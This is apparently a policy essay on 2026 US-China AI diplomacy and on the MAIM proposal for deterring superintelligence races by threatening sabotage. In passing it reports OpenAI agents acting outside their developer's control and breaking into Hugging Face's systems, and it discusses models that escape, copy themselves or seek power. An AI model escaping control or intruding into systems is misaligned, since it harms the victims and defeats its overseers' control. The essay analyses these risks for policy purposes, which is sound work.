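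Sacks was therefore right that any one company can slow down without permission, but several companies acting together may well need it. Joint action would keep a careful company from losing its place to a careless one. A law that limited all of them would remove most of the antitrust problem, because they would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with each other. But Sacks and Trump opposed that kind of regulation.

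### Trump from "hoax" to guardrails

Trump first responded to Amodei's essay with contempt. On 14 September, in a live phone call with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles, he called the danger "a hoax" and said robots would not take over the world. On another occasion he said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." He also wrote on social media that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president.

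Trump softened his language over the next two months. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*, October 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but he also said "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, November 2026).

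Trump's policy changed less than his tone. He had accepted some controls since June, when his administration withdrew Anthropic's models, but he still refused anything that might slow American companies relative to Chinese ones. A task force under an intelligence chief suggests that he saw AI mainly as a national security issue. The reasons for his change in tone are a matter of inference, but several pressures on him are well documented.

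Share prices give any president a strong reason to avoid a slowdown. Axios estimated in July that hopes for AI supported roughly 40 percent of the stock market, and that a record one-third of American wealth depended on those shares. An official pause could wipe out much of their value in days. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who leads the talks with China on AI, would also have to deal with a crash. In October he dismissed the idea that the AI boom posed a "systemic" risk to the economy (Ruberry (2026), in *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). If he is right, the country could survive a fall in AI shares, but the president's party would still suffer for it.

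Donors mostly push in the same direction. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Altman himself each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. This money may have bought little more than access, since the administration still restrained OpenAI in June 2026. But it makes OpenAI's support for pacing less convincing to politicians, who hear one message from its chief scientist and another from the fund its president helped start.

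Voters pushed Trump the other way before the midterm elections on 3 November. The polling centre AP-NORC titled its October survey *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Garekar described growing pressure on members of Congress as public feeling turned against AI and data centres. That pressure could explain why Trump created a task force a month before the vote and stopped calling the danger a hoax. But much of the anger was about electricity bills, water and noise, so a politician could satisfy many of these voters by restricting data centres, as a growing number of state legislators were doing, without addressing loss of control.

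Republicans also disagree among themselves about AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip Trump's tax and spending bill of a measure that would have blocked state AI laws. Senator Josh Hawley and Representative Nathaniel Moran have joined Democrats in sponsoring bills on loss of control, while Sacks and the investors around him see such bills as a threat to American leadership. Trump talks about guardrails but opposes "robust regulation," which lets him offer something to both groups, though he has not explained his position that way.

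Bessent's language moved in a similar direction. On 3 October he said that companies must own the risks they create and that the United States would propose a system for warning China of AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). Such a system would place almost no burden on American companies, so it meets Trump's condition that guardrails must not leave the country far behind. A slowdown could meet that condition only if China joined it.

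## US-China talks on AI, from Geneva in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on the dangers of AI in May 2024. By December 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. They had not agreed to limit the development or release of any model, and their accounts of the agreements sometimes differed.

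### A meeting in Geneva and a pledge in Lima

President Biden and Xi Jinping arranged the talks when they met in California in November 2023, and the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the Americans. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led a group that included officials from the science and industry ministries. Beijing's choice of a diplomat who handled relations with the United States suggests that it saw the meeting more as part of that relationship than as a discussion between technical experts.

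Each government published its own account afterwards. The Americans said the two sides had compared their approaches to AI safety, and that the US had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. The Americans were therefore most worried about the Chinese government deliberately misusing AI, and the Chinese about getting the chips to build it. The delegations never met again. Biden left office in January 2025, and the Trump administration did not resume the talks that year.

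In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this in their official accounts, in nearly the same words. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, but China had not.

The pledge covers only the decision to launch. AI could still run the early-warning systems that detect an attack, or recommend how to respond. A leader who has ten minutes to decide and relies on an AI system's report would still formally be in control. Neither side can inspect the other's command systems, so a violation would be hard to detect.

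This may matter less than it would for a limit on AI development. A leader gains little by giving a machine the power to start a nuclear war, even if the rival has done so, so a state will usually keep a promise not to. The exception is a state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack and wants retaliation to be automatic. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system for that purpose in the 1980s. China has far fewer warheads than the United States and might one day be tempted to do the same.

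### Scientists and other unofficial channels

While the official talks lapsed, scientists from both countries continued to meet. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023, bring together researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. In March 2024, two months before the Geneva talks, the group met in Beijing and proposed several red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Others ruled out systems that seek power or deceive their developers. In Shanghai in July 2025, the group called for red lines that outsiders could verify.

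The scientists were discussing loss of control directly well before their governments did. Some of their concerns may have reached Chinese officials, because Yao also helps lead China's AI safety institute. China's first safety framework, published six months after the Beijing meeting, warned that future AI might copy itself and seek power. That could be a coincidence, since the same ideas were common in published research. Most of the scientists who attend already take the danger seriously, so their agreement is a poor guide to what the two governments would accept.

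Other groups have worked on the practical obstacles. Brookings and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019 and have compiled a glossary that helps clarify ambiguous terms such as "loss of control". While in China in the spring of 2026, American researchers also brought up loss of control. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that experts met at Brookings in October to discuss how the new official dialogue could work.

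People in unofficial talks can explore an idea without committing anyone to it. A Chinese scientist can ask how a data centre inspection might work, but if a Chinese diplomat asked the same question, US officials might take it for an offer. But no one at these meetings can promise that a government will do anything.

### Guardrails without a text in Beijing

AI returned to the official agenda when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to Lawder's report from the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol on best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models.

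A protocol against terrorists and criminals was an easy place to start because they threaten both governments, and it would not have required either country to slow its own developers. It would not have addressed the risk of a model escaping from a company without any criminal involvement. It would also have been hard to carry out. A company has to control who uses a powerful model to keep it away from criminals, but China's leading developers publish models that anyone can download. American officials would also have had to tell their Chinese counterparts something about how American safeguards work, which could help a hacker get around them.

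The leaders signed nothing on AI, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Fudan University (2026) was more positive in a commentary published ten days after the summit, writing that the meeting had helped move AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue between the two countries. Both views have some merit, because the summit produced no commitments but assigned the subject to Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who were already meeting regularly about trade.

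The two governments also described their general relationship in slightly different terms. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit called for a constructive relationship "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". The Chinese version that Xinhua published in September puts "respect" first. Chinese officials often use that word when they object to American policy on Taiwan or technology exports. They may therefore regard chip controls as a breach of the basic understanding, while American officials see the controls as a separate matter.

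### Chinese demands and an American proposal

Around the end of August, commentators on Chinese state television demanded a scientific definition of AI safety that both countries could accept, and proof that any American rules applied equally to American companies.

Both demands had a reasonable basis. Two governments can hardly report AI incidents to each other if only one of them counts a politically embarrassing chatbot as an incident, and Chinese officials had grounds to doubt American rules they were not allowed to read. But the demands also suited Beijing, which could use them to reject almost any American proposal.

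Bessent and He met in Manhattan on 20 September, three days before Xi arrived for a state visit. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Bessent kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

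Chinese officials emphasised the format of the talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", a standard diplomatic phrase. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the talks the two sides' first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism. The ministry chose its words carefully because diplomats had already held a dialogue on AI in Geneva.

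The New York meeting was the trade mechanism's eighth round, while the Geneva talks had only one. The mechanism also has the advantage that both Bessent and He can take proposals directly to their leaders. But few people at the Treasury or China's commerce ministry would know how to respond if an AI model escaped onto the internet.

### The September texts

On the morning of the Washington summit, 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, referring to the Department of Justice. Hours later, Xi stood next to him at the White House and called for AI development to stay "always under human control". Roytburg points out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that Trump was rejecting guardrails in public while Bessent was proposing one in private.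 The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that this was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

The leaders differed more in tone than in substance. Xi's sentence did not commit China to delaying or restricting anything, and Trump approved the incident channel the next day.

The two governments then published separate texts. According to the White House, they had "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and had agreed to set up a communication channel for "SI incidents". In Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the item is seventh on the list. According to that text, the two governments agreed to establish an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents".

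The texts agree closely, except on what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", but the Chinese list does not use the term, and two months later Xinhua still wrote "AI" in its account of the Shenzhen meeting. The difference could cause confusion about when to use the channel. A Chinese official who takes "SI incident" to mean one involving a system far more capable than people might think the channel was for an emergency that has never happened, while an American official might expect a call about an ordinary chatbot.

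Neither text defines what counts as an incident. It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

Beijing agreed to both the dialogue and the channel, although the September texts met neither of the demands made on state television. The texts contain no shared definition of AI safety and nothing about how rules apply to American companies. Perhaps Chinese officials never meant the demands as firm conditions, or perhaps they thought talking and exchanging warnings committed them to too little for the conditions to matter. In the second case, they will raise the demands again if Washington ever proposes a limit.

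American officials also wanted to keep the dialogue limited. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (reported in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

### Shenzhen and the pledge on military decisions

Bessent described more ambitious plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

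Exchanging testing methods could give both governments the same evidence of danger. If American and Chinese testers ran the same test on their own models and both found that the models tried to escape, neither government could easily dismiss the result as the other's propaganda. But the most useful tests of models' hacking ability are the hardest to share, because they contain working examples of how to break into systems.

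Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they talked for about an hour. They also had to cover trade and Taiwan, and Trump wanted to discuss Iran, so they can't have spent long on AI. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) describes a familiar contrast, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi calling for human control.

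Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, which says Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It does not mention the dialogue, the incident channel or military AI. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

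The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He considered the agreement one of the trip's major achievements. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, a November report by Voice of America, notes that no written statement released after the talks included it.

Without a text, it is hard to know what the presidents agreed, because Bessent described the agreement in several ways. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that a human must be involved before anyone launches a "major military operation".

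These versions would permit very different weapons. The last version would allow a general to attack with a swarm of drones that choose their own targets, because a human was involved in launching the operation, but the first would forbid it. The first version would also seem to forbid the automatic guns that many warships use to shoot down incoming missiles, and no navy is likely to give those guns up. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word in the 2024 nuclear pledge, because an officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute is involved in the decision without having much control over it.

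*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. It would be harder to enforce than the nuclear pledge because the temptation to cheat is greater. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can act alone has an advantage in battle. An inspector could not tell whether a drone would be allowed to choose targets in a war, since its operators could change that with a software update.

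Even a precise agreement on this subject would do little about an escaped AI system. It restricts what commanders may deliberately delegate to a machine, but no one had told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. It would help in one case, where a misaligned system already controls weapons and a human has to approve each use. Bessent said that competition with China would not affect the pledge, and also insisted that American companies must keep their technological lead.

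### What each side had obtained by December

Several people and groups had asked the governments for more. The day before the Washington summit, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a series of steps to the UN Security Council, starting with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, followed by verification and a global alert system. The Center for American Progress wanted the two countries to explore pacing. The table compares these proposals, and those Bessent himself described, with the public results.

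| Proposal | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | In both governments' September texts |
| Channel for warning of incidents | In both September texts, without a definition of an incident |
| Protocol to keep powerful models from criminals and terrorists | Bessent announced it in May; not in the September items on AI |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent expected it in November; no published agreement |
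| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent reported it after Shenzhen; not in the Chinese account |
| Ban on using AI to make biological weapons | Not in the September items on AI |
| Means of verifying each other's commitments | Not in the September items on AI |
| Coordinated slowdown of frontier development | Not in the September items on AI |

The governments put in writing only the two measures that don't require anyone to change how they build or release AI. This fits the view of Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute. She told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI for global competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together" (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

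But rivalry is only one explanation for such modest results. Governments that distrust each other usually begin with small agreements, and the two sides had been discussing AI under Trump for only six months. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that the two governments might want to start with something relatively easy to build trust, but he meant farm goods and counted AI among the contentious subjects. Still, a cautious first meeting may lead to nothing more, as happened in Geneva.

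### How a warning could help in a crisis

The incident channel is the most concrete result of the talks, and the players in RAND's exercises had wanted something like it. Each government would use it mainly to persuade the other that an apparent attack was an accident.

A phone call alone does not establish who or what is behind an intrusion. Suppose that Chinese investigators trace an intruder in a bank's network to an American data centre, and think there is a 60 percent chance that American spies are responsible and a 40 percent chance that an AI model has escaped. A bare denial from Washington would not change that estimate.

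Suppose American officials also hand over the addresses of the computers involved, the passwords the agents stole and a list of the systems they entered. If a government hiding a spying operation would do this 10 percent of the time, and an honest one 80 percent, the investigators should raise their estimate of the probability of an accident from 40 to about 84 percent. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds as long as a guilty government would be much less willing than an honest one to share such details. The Chinese investigators can also check the details against their own records and use them to block the agents.

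The same details make a government reluctant to call. To explain how a model broke in, American officials might have to reveal a software flaw that nobody else knows about. Since 2021, China has required companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to its industry ministry within two days, and American analysts suspect that Chinese intelligence uses these reports for hacking. Chinese officials would have similar doubts about the NSA, which also collects software flaws.

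A channel will work only if the two governments agree on what should trigger a call. If the threshold is too low, each will receive so many reports of misbehaving agents that it stops reading them. If only threats to national security count, as in Bessent's September proposal, an official could decide that a break-in like the one at Hugging Face does not qualify because the victim is a private American company. A better test might be whether a system is acting outside its developer's control and can reach foreign networks. OpenAI's agents met that test by 8 July, before they entered Hugging Face's systems.

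In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. The agreement made it fairly clear when to call, and neither side had to admit fault or know the cause first. A similar rule for AI would be valuable because the cause of an AI incident may take weeks to establish.

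But a direct line to Beijing would have been useless in the week before OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own models, because the US government would not have known what to report. The quickest way to improve the channel may therefore be a domestic rule requiring companies to report escapes to the government promptly.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found on 17 November that no public statement had named the people who would staff the channel or explained what would happen after an alert. Whoever answers an alert would ideally understand a technical warning and have the authority to disconnect a data centre at any hour, but few officials in either country fit that description. In 1987 Washington and Moscow solved part of this problem by agreeing to set up centres, staffed day and night, to exchange messages about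 nuclear forces. The staff have no power to settle a crisis, but they make sure that messages reach officials who do.

### The record of US-China hotlines

American and Chinese leaders have had a direct telephone link since 1998, and their defence ministries since 2008. Neither line has been reliable in an emergency. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Clinton tried to call President Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not speak to him for about a week. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on the island of Hainan. American officials spent hours trying to reach anyone in Beijing who would talk about it.

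A dedicated defence line did not ensure that China would answer in a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing refused. Kurt Campbell, then Biden's senior adviser on Asia, had complained in 2021 that hotline calls rang endlessly in empty rooms.

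This silence has several explanations. Chinese officers generally cannot discuss a crisis with foreigners until the Party leadership has decided on a position, which may take days. Beijing also cuts off contact to show anger. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on climate change and drugs. Finally, some Chinese officials think that reliable crisis communications encourage American forces to take more risks near China, and have compared such communications to a seat belt for a speeding driver.

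Direct contact has worked when both sides wanted it to. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Chinese commanders feared a US attack. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called General Li Zuocheng to assure him that none was coming. He called again in January 2021, after the riot at the US Capitol. These calls are a good model for an AI crisis because Milley gave a frightened rival information it had no other quick way to get, without having to admit any wrongdoing.

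An AI incident might give Beijing a stronger reason to answer Washington than the crises of 1999, 2001 and 2023 did. Chinese leaders blamed the United States for those crises and lost little by making Washington wait. If an American model were spreading through Chinese networks, every hour of delay would hurt China. But Chinese officials would first have to believe the warning, and they might initially suspect a trick to make them shut down important systems.

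If the model came from a Chinese company, Beijing would have to decide whether to make the call. It might fear embarrassment, or worry that Washington would use the incident to justify more restrictions on Chinese technology. American officials would also be tempted to keep quiet, since an escape could lead to lawsuits and lower share prices. Moscow did not admit the Chernobyl accident in 1986 until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. An escaped AI agent may leave fewer signs of its origin, so a government could more easily hide the escape.

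The 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi on computer hacking is a closer precedent than the military lines. The two governments promised to respond promptly to requests for help with investigations, set up a hotline for cases that officials could not resolve, and arranged regular meetings of ministers. The last of these meetings took place in 2017, and Washington soon accused China of breaking its promise not to steal commercial secrets. By late 2026, the AI channel was less detailed than the 2015 agreement.

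### Dependence on the trade truce

The history of these hotlines suggests that the AI channel will be most vulnerable when relations are bad, which is also when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous. Its link to the trade talks makes it more vulnerable still. Ng reports that the two countries extended their trade truce until 10 January 2027. If the truce collapsed, Bessent and He would be leading opposite sides of a trade war while also being responsible for the AI talks. China's reaction to Pelosi's visit shows how quickly Beijing will suspend cooperation on an unrelated subject.

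According to Xinhua's list, the two armed forces agreed at the September summit to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", separately from the AI channel. Military officers would probably be among the first to respond to an intrusion that looked like an attack, so a military line could be a useful safeguard if the AI channel failed. But China has usually cut military contacts first, so both could fail together.

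Chip controls could also end the talks. The Chinese delegation complained about them in Geneva, and Roytburg reports that loosening them was one of Xi's main requests in September. Bessent kept the controls out of the New York talks, which made it easier to agree on an incident channel but left the Americans with little to offer in return for larger concessions from China. Washington tightened the controls just before the Shenzhen meeting, and the two sides arrived in a new dispute over them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

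The talks also depend heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Ng reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen there was never going to be a problem while the two of them were in charge. Bessent likewise said that the presidents' relationship now defines relations between their countries, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). That relationship has brought unusually frequent meetings, with a fourth due at the G20 summit in Miami in December. But Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his successor could drop the dialogue, as Trump dropped Biden's.

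## The proposal to deter a race by threatening sabotage

The talks of 2026 relied on good relations between Trump and Xi. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of restraint for governments that do not trust each other, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was at the time running Scale AI, a contractor that had lobbied for military spending on AI.

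Under MAIM, a state that sees a rival getting close to superintelligence sabotages the project. Each side knows the other would do this, so neither tries to build superintelligence. A superintelligence could let the rival dominate every other country if the rival kept control of it, and would threaten everyone if the rival lost control. Other governments would therefore have a reason to stop a reckless project even if the developer's own government trusted it.

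In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could get so far ahead, since American and Chinese AI are only months apart. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that a country whose AI systems did all its AI research could turn a small lead into a huge one.

### From spying to missile strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe measures. A state would start with milder ones and escalate only if its rival carried on.

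| Step | What the attacker needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spies or hackers inside the developer, and analysts who can judge what they find | Stops nothing by itself |
| Covert sabotage of training | Undetected access to the developer's systems or suppliers | Engineers can return to an earlier saved version of the model |
| Open cyberattack | Access to many different computer systems at the same time | Operators can disconnect machines before the damage spreads |
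| Missiles or drones against data centres and power supplies | Known locations, enough weapons, and the will to bomb a nuclear power | Risk of retaliation |
| Attacks on targets unrelated to AI | Readiness for a general war | Neither side can be sure of limiting it |

The lower steps look feasible. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that American AI data centres are not on track to withstand the most advanced state attackers. It also reports that Chinese state hackers have stayed inside critical American networks for months or years without detection. Hendrycks and Khoja add that frontier data centres are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat.

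Sabotage may not stop a project for long. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, points out that developers watch a training run closely and would probably notice interference. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis knows of, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides down but did not stop them.

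### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, and so could safely wait rather than strike first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this in a formula, in which a first strike is worthwhile only if the value of winning exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the cost of nuclear war and I is the cost of attacking.

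As an invented example, let D be 1,000 points and I be 10. If a strike has a 90 percent chance of disarming the enemy (π = 0.9), the prize must be worth more than about 122 points to justify attacking. If the chance is only 10 percent, the prize must be worth more than 9,100 points, or about nine times the harm of a nuclear war. Submarines and hidden missiles keep π low, so neither side attacks.

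In the same paper's model of an AI race, waiting is unsafe. The leading state either controls its AI and dominates its rival, which can no longer retaliate, or loses control and ruins both. A state that wants to stop its rival therefore has to act on uncertain intelligence, before the technology exists. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference, and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But China, unlike Iran, has hundreds of nuclear weapons with which it could retaliate.

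Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses Cold War logic. Peace then depended on neither side being able to get away with a first strike, whereas under MAIM both sides would constantly threaten one. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (March 2025), Mazarr, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

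The targets differ too. Nuclear missiles belong to armed forces and have no civilian use, whereas most of the data centres that train frontier models belong to private companies, and many also serve banks, hospitals and shops. An attacker might intend a limited strike on one AI project, but the victim could see it as an attack on the whole economy.

### Fear as a substitute for trust

In its simplest form, MAIM needs no treaty, because each government relies on its own spies and hackers rather than the other's promises. Hendrycks and Khoja say more stable forms would include inspections and other verification. They expect the threat of sabotage to lead governments to adopt these measures, because a wary state will not accept a halt unless it can detect cheating and stop it.

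MIRI finds the proposal circular because Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of attack to demand inspections, but a state needs the information from inspections to know when an attack is justified. Espionage may provide some of that information while security at AI companies remains poor. Without that information, a state would have to threaten something unrelated to the dangerous project, which would amount to blackmail.

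A government that gives in must also have some trust that its rival will stop the attacks and not race ahead in the meantime. Oscar Delaney, reviewing the debate in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while expanding its own. A settlement would be easier if China offered to limit its own development too, but the two sides would then be negotiating a joint slowdown, with the usual problems of verifying compliance.

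### Where to draw the line

A threat works only if the other side has some idea of what will trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that the trigger be "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research that runs entirely without people. Their example is a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation of AI.

MIRI objects that progress towards that point is gradual. A company could let AI write half its research code, then most of it, then choose the experiments, without any single step seeming to justify a war. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it a good deal after the main training run. A foreign government knows even less. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's inventors admit.

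Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threat. But everyone would notice a nationwide blackout. A vague threat is much less useful when the forbidden act happens on a company's private servers and looks like ordinary software development.

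MIRI would set the limit earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Outsiders can observe these more easily and would have more time to respond, but the limits would also delay useful AI.

### Hidden computing and better algorithms

A state that fears sabotage has a strong reason to hide its projects, spread them over many sites and tell foreigners less. Mazarr and his colleagues doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum support deterrence but warn that if better security made covert sabotage impossible, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

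Hendrycks and Khoja think that protecting projects so thoroughly would take a lot of time and effort and make a developer less competitive. If a rival did it anyway and refused to talk or allow inspections, they would take that as a sign of hostile intentions. But developers also need strong security to keep criminals from stealing models and to keep the models from escaping. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends purpose-built facilities that protect models from the most advanced state attackers. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might prefer less than the highest level of security, so that rivals could still see in, but it would be hard to justify asking this of OpenAI after the break-in at Hugging Face.

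Better algorithms are even harder to attack than hidden computers. If researchers find a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, a rival watching for huge data centres could miss the project. Even if the rival bombed the data centre, the researchers would still know the method and could have copies of it elsewhere. Delaney's list of possible Chinese measures accordingly includes assassinating leading researchers. Still, automated research needs a lot of compute to run experiments, so destroying enough chips would slow even a developer with much better algorithms.

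### Why a threatened state might carry on

Rehman and his colleagues raise a more basic problem. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or carries on and suffers a successful attack. Unless the attack brings some further punishment, the state may as well carry on, since the attack might fail or never come.

Suppose a finished superintelligence would be worth 100 points to a government, completing it would take resources worth 10, and an attack would have an 80 percent chance of stopping it. Carrying on would then be worth 10 points on average (20 percent of 100, minus 10), while giving up would be worth zero. To deter this government, the attacker has to add a punishment that takes away more than 10 points. If the government values superintelligence at 1,000 points, the punishment has to take away more than 190. A government is therefore harder to deter if it believes, as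 MAIM's inventors claim, that superintelligence would be enormously valuable.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a government that will not give up. That government would have to spend money on protection, and might choose slower methods that were less likely to provoke an attack. This is plausible, but the threat could also speed up development. Mazarr points out that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could then prevent the attack, so it has a reason to hurry, and developers are most likely to skip safety tests when they are hurrying.

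Mutual sabotage would also suit the state that is behind. Mueller and his RAND colleagues write that the state losing a race might gladly accept a loss of its own to inflict a larger one on its opponent. To deter sabotage, the leading state therefore has to threaten more than sabotage in return, which makes a wider war more likely.

### A Chinese training run three months from the line

Suppose American intelligence agencies tell the president that in three months a Chinese company will finish training a model that can do AI research without people. They have satellite pictures of the data centre, an estimate of its chips, and some stolen messages between engineers. Neither the agencies nor the company knows whether the model will work as well as the engineers hope. The agencies also don't know whether Xi has heard of it or whether the company has good safeguards.

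The warning could easily be wrong. Suppose that one in ten large Chinese training runs would cross the line, and that intelligence agencies raise an alarm for 80 percent of the dangerous runs and 20 percent of the harmless ones. Then 100 runs would produce eight correct alarms and 18 false ones, so an alarm would be right only about 31 percent of the time. The agencies could also misjudge the date. In August 1964 American intelligence thought China would probably not test its first nuclear bomb before the end of the year, but China tested it in October. American officials had considered attacking the programme and decided against it.

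| Option | What it might achieve | How Beijing might read it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | Better evidence, but less time to act on it | If discovered, as preparation for an attack |
| Call Xi and ask for an explanation | Could clear up a mistake or persuade him to delay the run | As a trick to slow China, and proof that spies are inside the company |
| Offer to stop a similar American run | Gives Xi something in return | As a real sacrifice, or a sign that America has a better model hidden |
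| Sabotage the run covertly | Perhaps weeks or months of delay | First as a technical fault, then as a reason to sabotage American companies |
| Attack the data centre openly by computer | Perhaps a longer delay, and a clear warning | As an attack on China's economy |
| Bomb the data centre | Destroys the chips there, but not copies of the model elsewhere | As the start of a war, perhaps over Taiwan |

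An alarm this unreliable would make it hard for the president to justify an open attack. Calling Xi and offering to stop an American run would be much less risky, and Xi's response would be informative. But the call would also give the company time to move copies of the model, so covert sabotage might look like a tempting compromise.

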